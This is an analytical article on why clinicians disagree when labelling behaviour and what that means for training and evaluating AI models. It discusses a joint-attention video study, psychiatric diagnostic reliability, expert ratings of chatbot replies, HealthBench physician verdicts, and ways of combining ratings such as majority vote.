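For the main study, Shi and Choo divided the task between two models. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts video, described each five-second segment in short factual sentences covering the parent's and child's gaze, actions and vocalisations. The clinicians had mentioned these three kinds of cue most when they explained their grades. Two members of the research team compared every description with the video and found that the model had described all three kinds of cue correctly in 81% of segments.

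The model's accuracy averaged 88% for actions, 87% for vocalisations and 86% for gaze. When a parent imitated a baby's babbling, the model attributed the baby's sounds to the parent as well. It also missed a child hitting toys and mistook writing for eating. In the video with the toy aeroplane, it repeatedly and wrongly reported that the child was looking at the parent. Clinician 2 had graded a segment of that video Poor because the child was not looking at the parent. An error in a single cue can therefore reverse the judgement a clinician would make from the description.

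The researchers corrected such mistakes by hand before the second stage. In that stage GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, took the descriptions of a whole video as input and graded each segment Strong, Moderate or Poor. In one condition it received only a definition of joint attention and instructions. In the other it also received the graded segments from all the other videos as examples. Shi and Choo compared its grades with the majority label and reported accuracy, kappa and macro-F1.

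Macro-F1 needs some explanation. For each grade, precision is the share of the segments given that grade by the model that truly carry it, and recall is the share of the segments carrying it that the model finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 values, so the ten Poor segments count for as much as the 469 Moderate ones.

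The simplest baseline for these results is a program that ignores the video and always answers "Moderate". It would be right on 469 of 615 segments, or 76%. Its kappa would be 0, because a rater who always gives the same answer agrees with the labels exactly as often as expected by chance. Its precision for Moderate would be 0.763 and its recall 1, giving an F1 of 0.865. Its F1 would be 0 for Strong and Poor, so its macro-F1 would be 0.865 / 3 = 0.29.

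| | Accuracy | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1, instructions only** | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| **GPT-4.1, many examples** | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| **Always "Moderate"** | 0.76 | 0 | 0.29 |

The program that ignores its input is 12 percentage points more accurate than the model. Accuracy is a poor measure here because three quarters of the labels are Moderate, so guessing Moderate every time scores well. Kappa shows that the model's grades carried a little information about the clinicians' majority judgement. Macro-F1 also favours the model, but the gain came mostly from Strong, and the model learned almost nothing about poor joint attention. With many examples, it scored 0.74 for Moderate, 0.52 for Strong and 0.06 for Poor.

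The examples even made the model worse at finding the rare Poor grade. With instructions only, it found seven of the ten segments labelled Poor, but only about one in 25 of the segments it graded Poor had that label, so it must have used the grade more than 150 times. With examples, it used the grade about 50 times and found two of the ten. It is unclear how many of the false alarms were real mistakes, because between 60 and 69 of the segments labelled Moderate or Strong had a Poor grade from one clinician, and the model was marked wrong if it agreed with that clinician.

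Shi and Choo print three examples from the prompt that show how difficult the task was. In one, a child silently places a white piece on a game board and looks at the board and pieces, and the grade is Moderate. In another, a child silently moves a white piece and looks down at the board, and the grade is Strong. In the third, a parent asks whether the child is getting the trains ready, and the child says "Train" while joining pieces of track. The grade is Poor, although this is the only child of the three who answers a parent. The clinicians may have had good reasons for these grades, since they saw faces, heard tones of voice and knew what had come before. Little of that reached the model, which had to infer the grading standard from sentences about gaze, actions and words.

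The choice of what to describe in such sentences favours some clinicians' style of judgement over others' before any model grades a segment. The descriptions have no separate line for emotional engagement, which matters most to Clinician 3. An earlier version of the research, *Human–AI Alignment of Multimodal Large Language Models with Speech-Language Pathologists* (Shi and Choo, 2025), compared smaller models with each clinician separately. The best model came closest to Clinician 1, who weighed all three kinds of cue fairly evenly, and reached an F1 of 0.66 for her Strong grades. Agreement with Clinician 3 was generally lower.

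That version also reports "over 75% average precision" in simulating expert judgement. This figure is not directly comparable with the later accuracy of 64%, because the two measure different things, and precision alone does not reflect the segments that a model misses. A program that always answered "Moderate" would have a precision of 74% for that grade against Clinician 1, who left 74% of segments as Moderate.

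All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them, so the 81% in particular is a poor guide to how well a current model describes a video. A better model would not necessarily raise the 64% by as much, because it would still have to predict the vote of three people who often disagreed. Shi and Choo regard their second-stage results as an upper limit for a fully automatic version of the same system, because people had corrected the descriptions first.

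### Whether the clinicians saw the same things

Shi and Choo conclude that experts share a way of observing but differ in their judgements. Asia Research News quotes Choo making the stronger claim that experienced pathologists "often agreed on what they saw, but differed on what it meant". The toy aeroplane example fits this claim well, but as a general finding the claim goes beyond what the study measured.

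All three clinicians referred to gaze, actions and vocalisations when they explained their grades. This shows that they used the same vocabulary, but they may still have observed different things. Two people can agree that gaze matters and disagree about whether a child looked at her father's face or at the toy in his hand. The researchers did not compare independent descriptions of the same segments from each clinician, so the study has an alpha for the clinicians' judgements but no corresponding figure for their observations.

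The paper reports a high kappa for observation, 0.92, but this measures agreement between the two members of the research team who checked the model's descriptions, so it does not supply the missing figure. Their task was easier than describing a segment from scratch, because they only had to decide whether an existing sentence was correct. Seeing the sentence first may also have inclined them to accept it. Even so, most of their disagreements concerned fine distinctions of gaze, the cue on which Clinician 2 relied most.

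The claim is still plausible. In Graham and colleagues' study, two coders who timed infants' looks at their mothers reached a kappa of 0.88, while 32 untrained raters agreed poorly on whether such looks were meant to share, to check or merely to respond. But the coders and raters differed in training as well as in task, and the mental health professionals who scored psychiatric interviews for Frumosu and colleagues agreed less about gaze than about anxiety. Clinicians' agreement on what they see probably depends as much on the camera angle as on the clinicians.

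The contrast between 81% and 64% is weaker evidence still, and it does not prove that machines can observe but not judge. The percentages come from different models on tasks with different numbers of possible answers. The researchers read the descriptions and then scored them, whereas the clinicians had graded the videos without seeing any model output. A fairer comparison would test both stages against labels that clinicians had produced independently.

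### Three people and 25 demonstrations

Shi and Choo call their study exploratory, which is fair given its size. Replacing one clinician could change the result considerably. Without Clinician 3, alpha would have been 0.31 instead of 0.19. The two clinicians in the pilot had agreed that strong joint attention meant consistent eye contact with active engagement, a criterion that would have excluded the child with the aeroplane. A team that stopped at two such clinicians might have concluded that the standard was clear. A larger group might disagree more than these three, who had trained in the same programmes, or might divide into a few recognisable schools of thought, but three people are too few to tell. The 638 segments are also less evidence than they appear, because one 12-minute video supplies more than a fifth of them.

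The videos were mostly demonstrations, many made by therapists to teach parents a technique. Shi and Choo believe that most of the children were neurotypical, which alone would make poor joint attention rare. Some of the techniques also make it hard to say what a good response from the child would be. Several videos show "active ignoring", in which the parent withholds attention from unwanted behaviour, and a child can hardly share attention with an adult who is withholding it. One clinician suggested that recordings of autistic children would be closer to her practice and might be easier to label consistently. If so, clinicians agree better on the children they usually assess than the alpha of 0.19 suggests, but nobody has yet tested this with the same three clinicians.

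The default grade affects alpha, the majority labels and the model's scores against them. A unanimous Moderate, such as the one for a child who handles Lego blocks and wonders aloud what they could be, means only that none of the clinicians marked the segment. Part of the raw agreement is therefore uninformative. The default also produces the large Moderate class that lets the always-Moderate program score so well. A third mark, for "moderate", would have shown which Moderate segments the clinicians had considered, though it would have taken them more time.

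### Design advice

Shi and Choo recommend that software for clinicians begin with observation. It would produce a timeline of where the child looked and what the child did and said, and the clinician would correct the entries and make the judgement herself. One of the pathologists said that collecting concrete examples of behaviour takes up much of her time, so even an imperfect draft could help. The results support this division of labour, but somebody has to check the gaze entries against the video, which reduces the time saved.

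For the judgement, the researchers suggest adapting a tool to the individual clinician who uses it, arguing that her criteria tend to remain stable. Their data cannot confirm this, because each clinician graded the videos only once and the study therefore has no measure of intra-rater reliability. Such a tool could also give the same child different grades at different clinics. For parents, the researchers prefer a consensus of several experts, but a consensus can leave out information, as the majority label in their own data shows.

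*More Than 1v1* (Shi and Choo, 2026) reports a follow-up with five families in which three pathologists reviewed the system's analyses of home videos. The pathologists found the descriptions of behaviour familiar and easy to read, but did not accept them as clinical judgements because the model had no information about a child's history or progress in therapy. They also advised against showing parents grades such as "Poor", which parents could take as a judgement of their own competence. The version for parents therefore replaced the grades with supportive summaries and suggestions, some of which the parents found accurate but "textbook-like". Shi and Choo warn that softening the feedback too much could hide a real concern and delay treatment.

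## Why trained experts disagree

Two of Shi and Choo's pathologists gave opposite grades to the child with the toy aeroplane because one gave more weight to speech and the other to gaze. Other disagreements have more mundane causes, such as a clinician missing something while she looks down at her notes. An agreement coefficient does not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement, but a developer should. A second viewing would correct the lapse of attention but would not resolve the dispute over speech and gaze.

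### Six sources and three kinds of noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case and divides it into three kinds. Level noise is a difference between raters' averages, as when one judge is harsher overall than another. Occasion noise is variation in one rater's judgements of the same case at different times, for instance when tired and when rested. Pattern noise is a difference in how raters respond to particular cases, so two judges who are equally harsh on average may still rank the same ten offenders differently. The table applies these terms to six common sources of disagreement about behaviour.

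| Source | Example | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Slip** | A clinician looks down at her notes and misses a child's glance. | Occasion |
| **Missing information** | A boy does not respond to his name. One clinician assumes that he can hear, and another suspects a hearing problem. | Pattern, or occasion if the guess changes from day to day |
| **Unclear instructions** | A manual tells raters to count eye contact but gives no minimum length. One counts every glance, and another counts only those that last a second. | Level, or pattern if the two readings differ only for some children |
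| **Stable strictness** | Two clinicians rank ten children in the same order, but one scores every child a point lower. | Level |
| **Different weighing of cues** | A girl talks to her father about a game without looking up. One clinician relies on her speech and another on her gaze. | Pattern |
| **Different views of good care** | A therapist sits quietly beside a boy who is lining up cars. One clinician approves because the therapist is following his interest, and another wants her to draw him into shared play. | Pattern, or level if one view is always more demanding |

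In ICC notation, *R* is level noise, while *E* contains both pattern and occasion noise. Researchers can estimate *R* from a single round of ratings, but to separate the two kinds of noise in *E*, they need raters to judge some cases twice. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which surgeons did this. On 12 of the 19 test cases, at least 20% of responses changed the second time. If a clinician changes her mind about a fifth of cases, two clinicians with identical standards would also disagree about a fifth of them. Without repeat ratings, researchers cannot tell how much of the disagreement between clinicians is occasion noise.

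In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman explains that noise is a statistical property of many judgements, so nobody can identify it in a single one. A developer who sees one clinician write "engaged" and another write "not engaged" therefore does not know which row of the table applies.

The word "noise" also implies that the variation is a fault. Sibony and Sunstein accept that pattern noise reflects people's values and preferences, but they still count it as a flaw wherever people expect consistency. That is reasonable in a clinic, where a child's referral should not depend on who watched the video. But calling the variation a flaw does not settle which of the two clinicians is right about the boy and his cars.

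### The baseline from psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists have measured their own disagreement for decades. In 2010 and 2011, the American Psychiatric Association tested draft criteria for the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, at eleven sites in the United States and Canada. Clarke and colleagues describe the design in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I*. The trials involved 279 clinicians and 2,246 patients, most of whom had two diagnostic interviews between four hours and two weeks apart. A different clinician conducted each interview, without knowing the patient's earlier diagnosis.

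*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports kappas for 23 diagnoses. Kappa was 0.69 for autism spectrum disorder, 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.61 for ADHD, but only 0.28 for major depression in both adults and children. Three diagnoses were below 0.20. Kappa also varied by site, and for ADHD it was 0.71 at one site and 0.45 at another. Regier and colleagues call values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good", which is generous by the field's earlier standards. In the 1970s, leading researchers considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory, according to *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026).

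Some of this disagreement probably arose because clinicians weighed the same symptoms differently. Regier and colleagues give the example of a patient who meets the full criteria for PTSD, depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder. One clinician records all four diagnoses, while another decides that PTSD accounts for every symptom. They agree only about PTSD, even if the patient told them both the same things. At the Houston site, where many patients had several of these conditions, kappa was 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for major depression.

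But the two clinicians often heard different information from the same patient. A patient might mention heavy drinking only in the second interview, or only to the clinician who asked. Regier and colleagues acknowledge that successive interviews bring out new information, so their kappas reflect differences in what clinicians knew as well as in how they judged it. The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* points out that the trials also did not examine the gain in reliability when one clinician follows a patient over time. Standardised interviews, which fix many of the questions in advance, have not solved the problem. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* pooled 57 studies and found moderate reliability that varied widely between them. *Psychometric evaluation of a DSM-5-based semi-structured parent interview for externalizing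 disorders* reports kappas of only 0.44 to 0.52 in preschool children for three types of ADHD and for oppositional defiant disorder.

Boberg and colleagues removed the differences in information by giving doctors identical written cases. They asked 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose up to two of nine cases each, choosing from a list of 30 disorders. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, and two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. For one case written to depict schizophrenia, 41% of the doctors diagnosed obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. For a different case, 94% diagnosed bipolar disorder. Boberg and colleagues suggest that many doctors fixed on conspicuous symptoms, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to signs of psychosis. Agreement did not differ significantly by professional grade or years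 of experience.

A written case supplies the observations, so these doctors only had to interpret them. Their disagreement is therefore better evidence of differing judgement than the grades in Shi and Choo's study, where the clinicians may have noticed different things. The 0.48 figure depends heavily on the choice of cases, four of which concerned schizophrenia or a related disorder, and is not directly comparable with the DSM-5 kappas. It still shows that a good deal of disagreement remains when everyone has the same information.

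The three pathologists also judged the same video, yet their alpha for joint attention was only 0.19, far below the kappa of 0.69 for autism. Although the two figures come from different tasks and populations, the gap is not surprising, because a grade for five seconds of play may depend on a single glance. Clinicians can agree on a diagnosis of autism and still disagree about most moments in a recording of the child.

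### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, argue that experts can disagree on principle. They wrote 90 messages of the kind that people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, and collected replies from four language models. Three psychiatrists then scored all 360 replies on eight five-point scales: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, actionability and boundaries (how clearly the reply conveyed the limits of a chatbot's role and advised professional help). Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, scoring practice replies and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written which reply.

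These psychiatrists rated replies, not patients, so their scores show how far they agreed about what a good response looks like. That question is more like the dispute over the therapist and the boy with the cars than the question of whether a child made eye contact.

The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. All eight values are "poor" on Cicchetti's scale. The ICC for the average of the three psychiatrists' scores was still only between 0.223 and 0.556.

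Disagreement was greatest over psychosis and suicide. Jafari and colleagues measured it as the average distance of the three psychiatrists' scores from their mean. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. Disagreement was 0.60 both for replies that might reinforce hallucinations and for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage. However, the contrast is modest, and each kind of risk had only nine messages. The psychiatrists' scores were usually fairly close together, and disagreements of this size would have produced higher ICCs if the replies had varied more in quality.

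Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three outlooks. Rater A put safety first and asked "could this hurt someone?" about every reply. Rater B cared most about whether a person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the person close the chat. Rater C stressed culture and circumstances, because advice that suits one community might be wrong for another. The three also seem to have used the scales differently. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90), while Rater C's were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

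### Whether the disagreement is irreducible

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement could not resolve this disagreement. They point out that it persisted after the calibration session and that each psychiatrist gave a coherent account of their standards. They think further discussion would either produce conformity or force someone to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. They also call the disagreement systematic, because Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%.

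That last pattern could reflect differences in strictness, which are the easiest kind of disagreement to correct because a developer can subtract each rater's average. Jafari and colleagues report the ICC for agreement but not the ICC for consistency, which ignores differences in strictness. Their published averages still limit how much the correction could help. Whole-number scores with a given average must have a certain minimum spread, and the smaller the spread, the larger the share of the variance that strictness can explain. On seven of the eight scales, removing strictness would not raise the ICC above about 0.45, even with the smallest spread compatible with the published figures. The exception is empathy, where the raters averaged 4.19, 3.65 and 2.94 and the same calculation allows an ICC of up to 0.75. Strictness is a substantial part of the problem on some scales, but correcting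 for it would not make the three psychiatrists' scores interchangeable.

The gap between raters was largest for boundaries, where Rater A averaged 3.82 and Rater C averaged 2.13. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. In the interview, Rater C explained that a reply deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI. Rater A was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues treat this as a conflict of values about the proper role of AI.

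The disagreement may have a more mundane cause in the wording of the scale. It defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which combines two faults. A 3 requires a partial disclaimer, and a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A reply that has no disclaimer but stays within its role and recommends seeing a doctor fits none of these levels. Rater C apparently scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the sensible conduct. C's approach fits the scale's wording better. The two may well disagree about whether chatbots need disclaimers, but the scores cannot show how strongly, because the instructions left each rater to decide which fault mattered.

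A second calibration session after the first 30 replies could have exposed the problem early, since Rater C was surprised by how few replies contained a reminder and would probably have mentioned it. Jafari and colleagues are right that repeated discussion can make raters conform, but raters can agree on what a 2 means without giving up their own views of good care.

On both harm scales, a 5 means no harm, so Rater C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, the highest of the three raters, indicate that C saw the least potential harm. Jafari and colleagues interpret them as showing that C saw the most, and cite this as evidence of a single demanding outlook. Rater C could have used the scale backwards, but then a severity average of 4.73 would mean that C expected most replies to lead to death or irreversible harm, which is hard to believe when the other two averaged 4.32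 and 3.94. More probably, C considered the replies safe but impersonal and short of disclaimers. That view is also coherent, but it differs from the one Jafari and colleagues describe.

The interviews are weaker evidence than they appear, because people can give principled reasons for scores they assigned partly out of habit or haste. The researchers also searched the transcripts specifically for explanations of the statistical patterns. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so we don't know how consistently each would have scored the same reply. And because only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, we can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. A second psychiatrist who stressed culture might have scored boundaries quite differently.

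Jafari and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call their result an "existence proof", ask for replication and concede that better calibration might help. The study establishes that three qualified psychiatrists with a detailed rubric can produce labels too inconsistent for a developer to rely on any one of them. Differing views of care very probably contributed. But to call the disagreement irreducible, researchers would have to show that it persists under clearer instructions and is greater than the inconsistency in each rater's own repeated judgements.

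### HealthBench: 186 physicians and 60,896 judgements

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), a much larger study of chatbot replies, suggests a different conclusion. It analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing chatbots. Each verdict records whether a reply met a written criterion, on subjects such as emergency referrals or asking for missing context. The study counted each combination of a conversation, a reply and a criterion as one case, which gave 29,511 cases across 34 criteria. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians gave verdicts. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

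The physicians agreed somewhat better than Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, but not well. On average, 22% of pairs disagreed. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", physicians choosing at random in that proportion would have disagreed only about 35% of the time, which puts alpha at about 0.38.

To find the sources of variation, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model of this form:

verdict = overall average + physician + criterion + residual

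Differences in how lenient the physicians were in general accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. The residual, which covers everything else, accounted for 81.8%. The low physician share is a good result, because it means that the physicians differed little in general leniency. It is not a reliability coefficient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

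The residual has been interpreted as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but it also includes differences between cases on which physicians agree, because the model has no term for the case. Suppose that two physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another fails it. The physicians and the criterion are the same for both replies, so neither can explain the different verdicts. The model therefore puts a real difference in quality into the residual.

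The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the residual is of this kind. The variance within a case is 0 if two physicians give the same verdict and 0.5 if they differ. Since 22% of pairs differ, the average variance within cases is 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.181. Physicians' general leniency accounts for 2.4 percentage points of this, leaving about 58 points for all other disagreement. The remaining 23 or so points of the 81.8% residual must come from real differences between replies. The residual therefore overstates how much of the variation is unexplained conflict between physicians, although general leniency is still only about 4% of the variance within cases.

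The most useful finding concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the uncertainty they contained. Some were uncertain because of a gap that someone could fill, such as missing context or an ambiguous phrase. Others were uncertain only because medicine has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases:

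| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| **Medical ambiguity only** | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| **Missing context or unclear wording** | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a dispute are the number of disputed cases divided by the number of undisputed ones. They were 28/72 = 0.39 where information was missing and 13.2/86.8 = 0.15 where there was no uncertainty, which gives the ratio of about 2.55. Genuine medical ambiguity made almost no difference to the odds. Two physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can easily agree on whether a reply says so, but when the conversation leaves out information, each may assume different facts about the patient.

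The comparison does not prove that the missing information caused the disputes. Criteria differ between conversations, and those on seeking context had the highest rate of disagreement of any group, at 30%. Conversations with gaps may have criteria that are harder to apply, and the analysis does not adjust for this. The three categories also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling every gap would leave most disputes unexplained. Some of these may be occasion noise, meaning that the same physician would judge the same case differently at another time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so the share of disputes caused by such inconsistency is unknown.

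### What could reconcile the two studies

Both studies asked doctors to assess chatbot replies, but scores seem to depend far more on which doctor gave them in Jafari and colleagues' study than in HealthBench. On the Jafari study's boundaries scale, the published scores imply that differences in doctors' average strictness account for at least a third of the variance, compared with 2.4% in HealthBench. Much of this gap may come from how the two teams asked their questions and analysed the answers.

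One difference is that the HealthBench figure measures leniency across all criteria together, which can hide large differences on individual ones. In the psychiatric study, raters B and C had overall averages of 3.76 and 3.64, so a model with one term for each rater would find them almost equally strict. But C scored 1.41 points lower than B on boundaries and 0.79 points higher on severity of harm. Borgohain and Mariathas found signs of the same pattern in HealthBench when they added a term that let each physician be stricter on some criteria than on others. This term accounted for about half of the variance that their first model had assigned to the criteria, or roughly 8% of the total. With general leniency included, stable personal differences would make up about 10% of all variance and a sixth of the disagreement within cases. Doctors' individual standards therefore matter more in HealthBench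 than the 2.4% suggests, though still much less than they do on the boundaries scale.

Disagreement also depends on the form of the answer. HealthBench asked physicians whether a reply met one written criterion, yes or no, so a slightly stricter physician changes the verdict only on borderline replies. On a five-point scale for a broad quality such as empathy, a stricter psychiatrist can give every reply a lower score. A broad scale also leaves more room for personal views of good care than a specific question does, such as whether a reply advised the user to call an ambulance.

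The number of raters is another likely reason. With only three, one unusual rater can dominate the results, as C does on boundaries, whereas an unusual rater among 186 physicians contributes a tiny share of the verdicts. The subject may also matter, since psychiatrists belong to schools of therapy that disagree about what makes a conversation helpful, while many of the HealthBench questions concern general medicine. Neither study can separate the effect of the specialty from that of the format.

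Missing information may connect the two results more closely than any of these differences. The psychiatrists saw one message and one reply, with no history and often no age. Rater B told the interviewers, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Rater C insisted on disclaimers partly because a chatbot lacks information about how isolated its users are and whom they can consult. So the clinical philosophy that Jafari and colleagues describe is also partly a way of handling missing information. If the psychiatrists had known that the user was an adult who already had a therapist, A and C might have rated some replies more similarly.

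The same uncertainty affects labels for children's behaviour. A clinician who watches ten minutes of video does not know whether the child slept badly, hears well or has played this game every day for a month. Researchers could test how much this matters by giving clinicians background information for a random half of the recordings. They could also ask the clinicians to rate a sample again some weeks later to see how consistent each one is. If clinicians disagree less when they have the background information, the difference is due to missing information. If they still disagree with each other more often than with their own earlier ratings, and the instructions are clear, they most likely weigh the cues differently or want different things for the child.

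## Majority vote and other ways to combine ratings

When several clinicians rate the same clip and disagree, the developer has to decide what to train the model on. Most developers use the majority label, and there is a simple arithmetic argument for doing so.

### The case for voting

Suppose that every clip has a correct label, that each of three raters chooses it 70% of the time, and that they make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three raters are right or when exactly two are:

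0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single rater. With five such raters the figure rises to 83.7%, and with 21 to about 97%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, with juries and assemblies in mind. Voting also usually corrects slips such as a missed glance, because clinicians rarely look away at the same moment.

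When the ratings are measurements, the mean or the median can take the place of a majority vote. *Automated Left Ventricular Dimension Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence* (Howard, Stowell and colleagues, 2021) describes how a group of British hospitals tested a neural network that measures the heart's main pumping chamber on ultrasound images. Thirteen experts each marked 200 images twice, without seeing their own earlier marks or anyone else's, and the median of their measurements became the reference. For the chamber's diameter, differences from this reference had a standard deviation of 4.4 mm for individual experts and 3.5 mm for the network, although each expert had a small advantage because the median included his or her own measurements.

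Averaging suits this task because the chamber has a true width that doesn't depend on the experts' opinions. If one expert measures 41 mm and another 45 mm, the true width may well be 43 mm. Much of the experts' disagreement came from placing their marks at different points along the chamber's length, which had little effect on the width they measured. But both the experts and the network had trouble telling the chamber's back wall from the nearby valve, and if most of a panel makes the same mistake, the median will be wrong too.

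### What a vote takes for granted

The figure of 78.4% depends on the assumptions that each clip has one correct label, that each rater is right more often than wrong, and that the raters' errors are independent. Ratings of behaviour often violate all three.

Whether a clip has one correct label depends on how the label is defined. If "engaged" means that the child is touching the test materials, there is a correct label, and a majority vote will probably identify it. If the definition requires clinicians to weigh speech against gaze, two of them can apply it correctly and still disagree. Averaging such ratings may produce a standard that nobody holds, as Jafari and colleagues argue about their three psychiatrists. On the scale for boundaries, Rater A gave 170 chatbot replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those replies a 2. The two scores average 3, which neither psychiatrist gave to any of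 those 163 replies.

Raters who are accurate overall can still miss most cases of a rare category, and a majority vote can miss even more. Suppose a child is disengaged in 5% of clips, and each of three raters notices 40% of those clips and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Each rater is right about 95% of the time. A majority vote raises that to almost 97% because it removes nearly all the false alarms, but it finds only 35% of the disengaged clips. With 21 such raters, it would find about 17%. In the joint attention study, the vote similarly removed most of the "Poor" grades.

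Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found that annotators missed factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. The annotators, who included medical professionals, students and AI researchers, marked the sections of each answer that contained an error. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of which had led annotators to disagree with each other or with a language model. In 70% of comparisons, the expert found an error in a section the annotator had passed. In less than 3%, the annotator had marked an error where the expert found none. A vote among these annotators would have missed most of the errors. The 70% overstates how often annotators miss errors in general, because the researchers selected sections that showed signs of trouble.

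Independence is the assumption clinicians are least likely to meet. Suppose clinicians A and B trained together and always give the same answer. The majority label is then always their answer, which is right 70% of the time, and the third clinician's vote never changes it. Missing information also limits the majority's accuracy. If 15% of clips mislead everyone, perhaps because nobody on the panel knows that a child is hard of hearing, the majority can be right at most 85% of the time, however many raters there are.

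Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *Move by Move*, had a language model sort therapists' remarks into ten types of therapeutic "move". The model classified each remark five times, and the majority became the label. This removes random variation between runs, which was very small, but leaves any misunderstanding of the categories that all five runs share. The researchers also compared the labels with those of five psychologists, and found that the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The psychologists' alpha ranged from 0.71 for asking questions to 0.19 for supporting change, so for some moves there was little human agreement to match.

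### How the panel and the rule decide the label

If a girl talks to her father without looking up, clinicians who judge engagement by speech would label her "engaged", and those who judge it by gaze would label her "not engaged". On a panel of three, any two who share a criterion outvote the third. If 60% of all clinicians go by speech and a developer recruits three at random, the probability that the panel labels her "engaged" is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. More than a third of such panels would label the same clip "not engaged".

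A panel of 101 randomly chosen clinicians would label her "engaged" about 98% of the time. The label would be stable, but it would reflect only which criterion is more popular, and 40% of clinicians would still reject it. Developers also rarely recruit at random. If they recruit their three clinicians from one centre, that centre's criterion would determine the label.

When a rating scheme has more than two categories, the winning label can depend on how finely the scheme divides the behaviour. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats choosing a label as a problem in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, with annotators as the voters. Suppose three of seven clinicians label a clip "not engaged", two "engaged with the toy" and two "engaged with the father". The label with the most votes is "not engaged", although four of the seven thought the child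 was engaged with something. If the developer had merged the two kinds of engagement before the vote, "engaged" would have won.

Some cases have no majority. For *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists examined 792 skin lesions. They were unanimous on 424 and reached a majority on another 296. On the remaining 72 (9%), no diagnosis had more than four votes, so the most experienced pathologist decided. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* instead discarded any eye to which three ophthalmologists gave three different grades. Discarding is simple, but it removes the hardest cases from the test.

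*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) points out that even when one answer wins outright, majority vote discards the minority's answers and hides the size of the majority. A five-to-four label then looks the same as a unanimous one. When two answers tie and an outside rule picks one, a model that chooses the other counts as wrong, although just as many raters chose it.

The rule for combining ratings can also affect whether one model looks better than another. Cif, Souei and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-model-based multi-label phenotyping of combined hyperkinetic movement disorders*, tested software that lists the movement disorders visible on a patient's video. They scored each list by its overlap with the clinicians' list, dividing the number of disorders on both lists by the number on either. With permissive labels, a system that traces the whole outline of the body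 and an older one that tracks a few joints both scored 0.63. With labels that required the clinicians to agree, the newer system scored 0.93 and the older one 0.76.

### Discussion, arbiters and senior experts

Instead of counting votes, researchers can use adjudication, in which people review the disputed cases and settle them. The procedures vary greatly, even for AI tools that are already medical products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test tools that analyse eye images. One person had graded the images in 29 datasets, two people in 43, and three or more in 41. The publications did not give the number for the other 54. When graders disagreed, teams discussed the image, voted, passed it round until everyone agreed, or asked a senior clinician to decide.

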